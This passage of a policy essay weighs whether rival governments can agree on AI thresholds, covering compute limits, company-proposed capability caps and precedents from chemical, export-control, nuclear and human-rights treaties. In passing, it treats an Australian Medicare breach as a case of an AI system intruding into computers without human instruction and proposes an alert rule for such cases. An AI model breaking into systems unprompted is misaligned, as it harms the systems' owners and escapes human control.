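Optimists argue that a definition could cover only a few companies, since Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above 10^26 operations. If two governments agreed on a definition and perhaps a dozen companies complied, the agreement would cover most frontier models. Chemical industry inspectors, by comparison, must track thousands of factories.

They also point out that some of the dangers threaten everyone. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain if a terrorist used a model to make a virus, which is probably why non-state actors were the first subject on which Bessent reported progress. The Australian case adds a commercial reason to agree. Australia can't inspect a training run in California, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of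 the June breach until September. Many other countries without a leading laboratory are in the same position and would benefit from a rule about when developers must tell them about a breach.

Definitions can also spread without a treaty. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use the threshold of 10^26 operations that began as a temporary measure under Biden. Legislators copied one another because companies prefer to follow a single definition. If legislators in other countries did the same, most of the world could share a threshold before diplomats proposed one.

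But copying also spreads mistakes. By the time Illinois adopted the figure of 10^26 operations, Anthropic was training some of its best models with fewer. The three US states also didn't have to trust a rival, since they share a federal government and regulate the same few companies.

AI companies have started to propose limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit over time. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, although he disputed OpenAI's choice of perplexity as the measure.

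This is the most promising part of the optimists' case, because companies can measure their models privately and change the method quickly if it fails. Governments could later adopt whatever worked. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law unless a government approves the arrangement. The proposal also does little about China unless Chinese laboratories join. One of them, Zhipu, signed a voluntary promise in Seoul, but a promise to slow down would require it to give up much more.

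### Who gains from a threshold?

Sceptics think that governments want powerful models too much to limit them. Bessent said in May that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China, and in September Trump gave the same reason for his reluctance to add guardrails. A model that finds flaws in software can be used to protect one country's banks or break into another's, so a country that gives up the best model may be giving up a weapon as well as a product.

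Any threshold also affects the leading country and its rival differently. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on an agreed test and the rival's best scores 90.

- If both agree not to go above 100, the rival catches up while the leader waits. The leader will refuse.
- If every new model above 95 needs a year of safety testing but existing models are exempt, the leader keeps its model and the rival has to wait. The rival will refuse.
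- If the limit is 150, neither loses anything for now. Both might sign, but the limit won't restrain anyone until their models get much better.

The third option has some value, because models are improving quickly and the two countries could use the time to work out how to check each other's scores. It is also close to what Altman and Brockman suggested. The difficulty comes later, when the leading country reaches 149 and has to decide whether the agreement is worth keeping.

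Checking a model is difficult even when both sides are honest, because testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests. A government would be giving its rival's scientists access to a model it hopes to keep from them. Kyle Chan of Brookings said, according to EconoTimes, that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, but he warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

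Recent events support the sceptics. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring US licences for some trade in advanced chips through Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Business Standard, the rule is meant to stop China and other adversaries from using American chips in foreign data centres. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a shared definition of powerful AI would become the basis for further restrictions on what China can obtain.

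Still, the sceptics' evidence is mostly about limits and regulation. Two governments can reject every limit and still agree on when to alert each other. An alert rule can be based on what happened, without any measure of how powerful the model is. For example, each side could promise to report any case in which an AI system breaks into a computer in the other's territory without a human telling it to. That rule would have covered the Medicare breach if it had happened in China, whatever the model's training compute.

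### Lines that governments have agreed before

States have agreed on technical lines for dangerous things several times, even while hostile to each other. Three of these resemble those proposed for AI.

#### Chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use, and no country may hold more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that companies now use to make plastics. A government must declare any site that produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit if the site produces more than 200 tonnes.

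The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears in the convention's schedules, which are its lists of chemicals. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal from the day somebody makes it as a weapon, even if diplomats take years to list it. Governments use the schedules to decide what to declare and inspect.

Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The decision by member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention to add such agents to Schedule 1 took effect 27 months later, in June 2020. At the rate METR has reported, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 180-fold in that time.

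The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly because a chemist can identify a chemical such as phosgene from a sample, and its properties don't change. It also helped that most armies had come to see chemical weapons as not very useful, and that every member accepted the same ban. None of this is true of powerful AI models. Armies want them, and their abilities change with new tools and further training.

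But the separation between the ban and the schedules would be worth copying. Governments could forbid the release of any model that gives novices expert-level help with a biological weapon, however little compute its developer used. They could use a compute threshold only to choose which laboratories to inspect first. Developers who stayed under the threshold would avoid only routine inspections.

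#### Export-control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member states that agree on lists of sensitive goods, from machine tools to computers. It isn't a treaty, and each government makes its own decisions about exports. It works in large part because the commitment is modest, and no member has to let anyone inspect its laboratories.

Such lists have included performance limits for computers for decades, and governments have often had to revise them. In January 2001, President Clinton announced that he would raise the American limit for exports to countries such as China and Russia from 28,000 to 85,000 million theoretical operations per second. A year later, President Bush raised it to 190,000, nearly seven times the limit before Clinton's announcement. The increases were needed because servers with several processors, which any business could buy, kept reaching the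 existing limit.

A compute threshold for AI models needs revising just as often, but it has to be lowered to keep up with better training methods. When Clinton and Bush raised the limit for computers, they freed companies from paperwork, and computer makers lobbied them to do it. Lowering an AI threshold would bring more companies under regulation each time, and those companies would lobby against it.

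In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that added some AI models to the US export control list. It would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Exports of weights are harder to control than exports of machine tools, which customs officers can find in containers, because a company or a thief can send weights over the internet.

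The larger problem is that export lists are agreements among suppliers about what to keep from others. China isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia is, and it can block changes to the lists because members decide by consensus. The lists are good evidence that friendly governments can maintain a technical threshold together, but not that rivals can agree to limit themselves.

#### The nuclear "significant quantity"

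The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors use the figure to decide how often to visit a site and how much missing material they must be able to detect.

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 104.2, 0.8 kilograms are unaccounted for, a tenth of a significant quantity. That may be measurement error, but if they measured 97, they would have to find out what had happened to the missing 8 kilograms.

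Critics have argued since the 1990s that a skilled designer needs much less than 8 kilograms. The agency has kept the figure, and the system has survived, because a threshold that everyone accepts and can measure is useful to inspectors even if it is somewhat too high. This precedent gives some support to the case for compute thresholds.

Nuclear safeguards are only a limited precedent for AI. The physical properties of plutonium don't change, but by one estimate algorithmic efficiency has improved about sixfold a year, which reduces the computing power needed for a given capability. If bomb design had improved as quickly, the 8 kilograms of plutonium needed for a weapon would have fallen to 1.3 kilograms after one year and about 220 grams after two. Nuclear accounting also detects theft by finding that plutonium is missing, whereas a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

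Chips resemble plutonium more than models do, because few companies can make advanced ones, inspectors can count them, and stealing them requires physically removing them. An agreement on how many chips each country has in declared data centres, and roughly what they are used for, might therefore be easier to check than one on capabilities. But inspectors who found all the chips would still have to work out whether anyone was using them to train a dangerous model. The US government has also kept chip controls out of its talks with China.

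The nuclear threshold also reflects a bargain that would be hard to repeat for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons, while the others promised not to build any and accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. The significant quantity therefore mostly constrains countries that had already agreed not to build a bomb. With AI, the United States and China would be writing a rule that applied to their own laboratories.

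### Is agreement easier on rights?

Governments disagree more about rights than about keeping nerve agents from terrorists. The EU bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, while OMB lets US agencies use it if they follow the minimum practices. China's rules for AI services partly serve political control. Yet the only AI treaty that would legally bind its members concerns rights.

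The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers AI with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Countries that join must offer safeguards to the people affected when a system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". This threshold is close to the American category of rights-impacting AI, which was still in force when the United States signed the convention that month. Seven months later, OMB dropped the requirement to notify people of adverse decisions, one of the safeguards that would have made ratification easier to justify.

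The convention isn't in force yet. Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June. As of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention requires five, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The convention would take effect at least three months after the last required ratification. If that came on 10 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

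Even then, the convention's coverage would vary. Members must apply it to public authorities and companies acting for them, but can choose how to deal with other companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies directly, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. An applicant rejected by a supermarket's hiring tool might therefore have different protection in Oslo, Kyiv and Paris. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

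Of the five steps, the convention would reach binding commitments without first reaching shared coverage or equivalent duties. That could be its main weakness, since a government could comply without changing much, but it may also be why so many different governments signed. A treaty with a closed list of high-risk uses would have been more useful to companies planning ahead, but Japan and the United States would probably not have signed it.

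The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention gives a fair idea of what to expect. More than 50 countries have joined it, including several outside Europe, but it spread slowly, one legislature at a time. Governments opened an updated version for signature in 2018, with new protections against automated decisions. Seven years later, it still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

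A treaty on rights can gain members slowly because each country that joins helps its own people. If Switzerland and Norway ratify the AI convention and the United States doesn't, a Norwegian applicant is no worse off. A limit on the most powerful models achieves much less if only some countries join. If twenty countries without a leading laboratory signed one, the models they worry about would be as dangerous as before.
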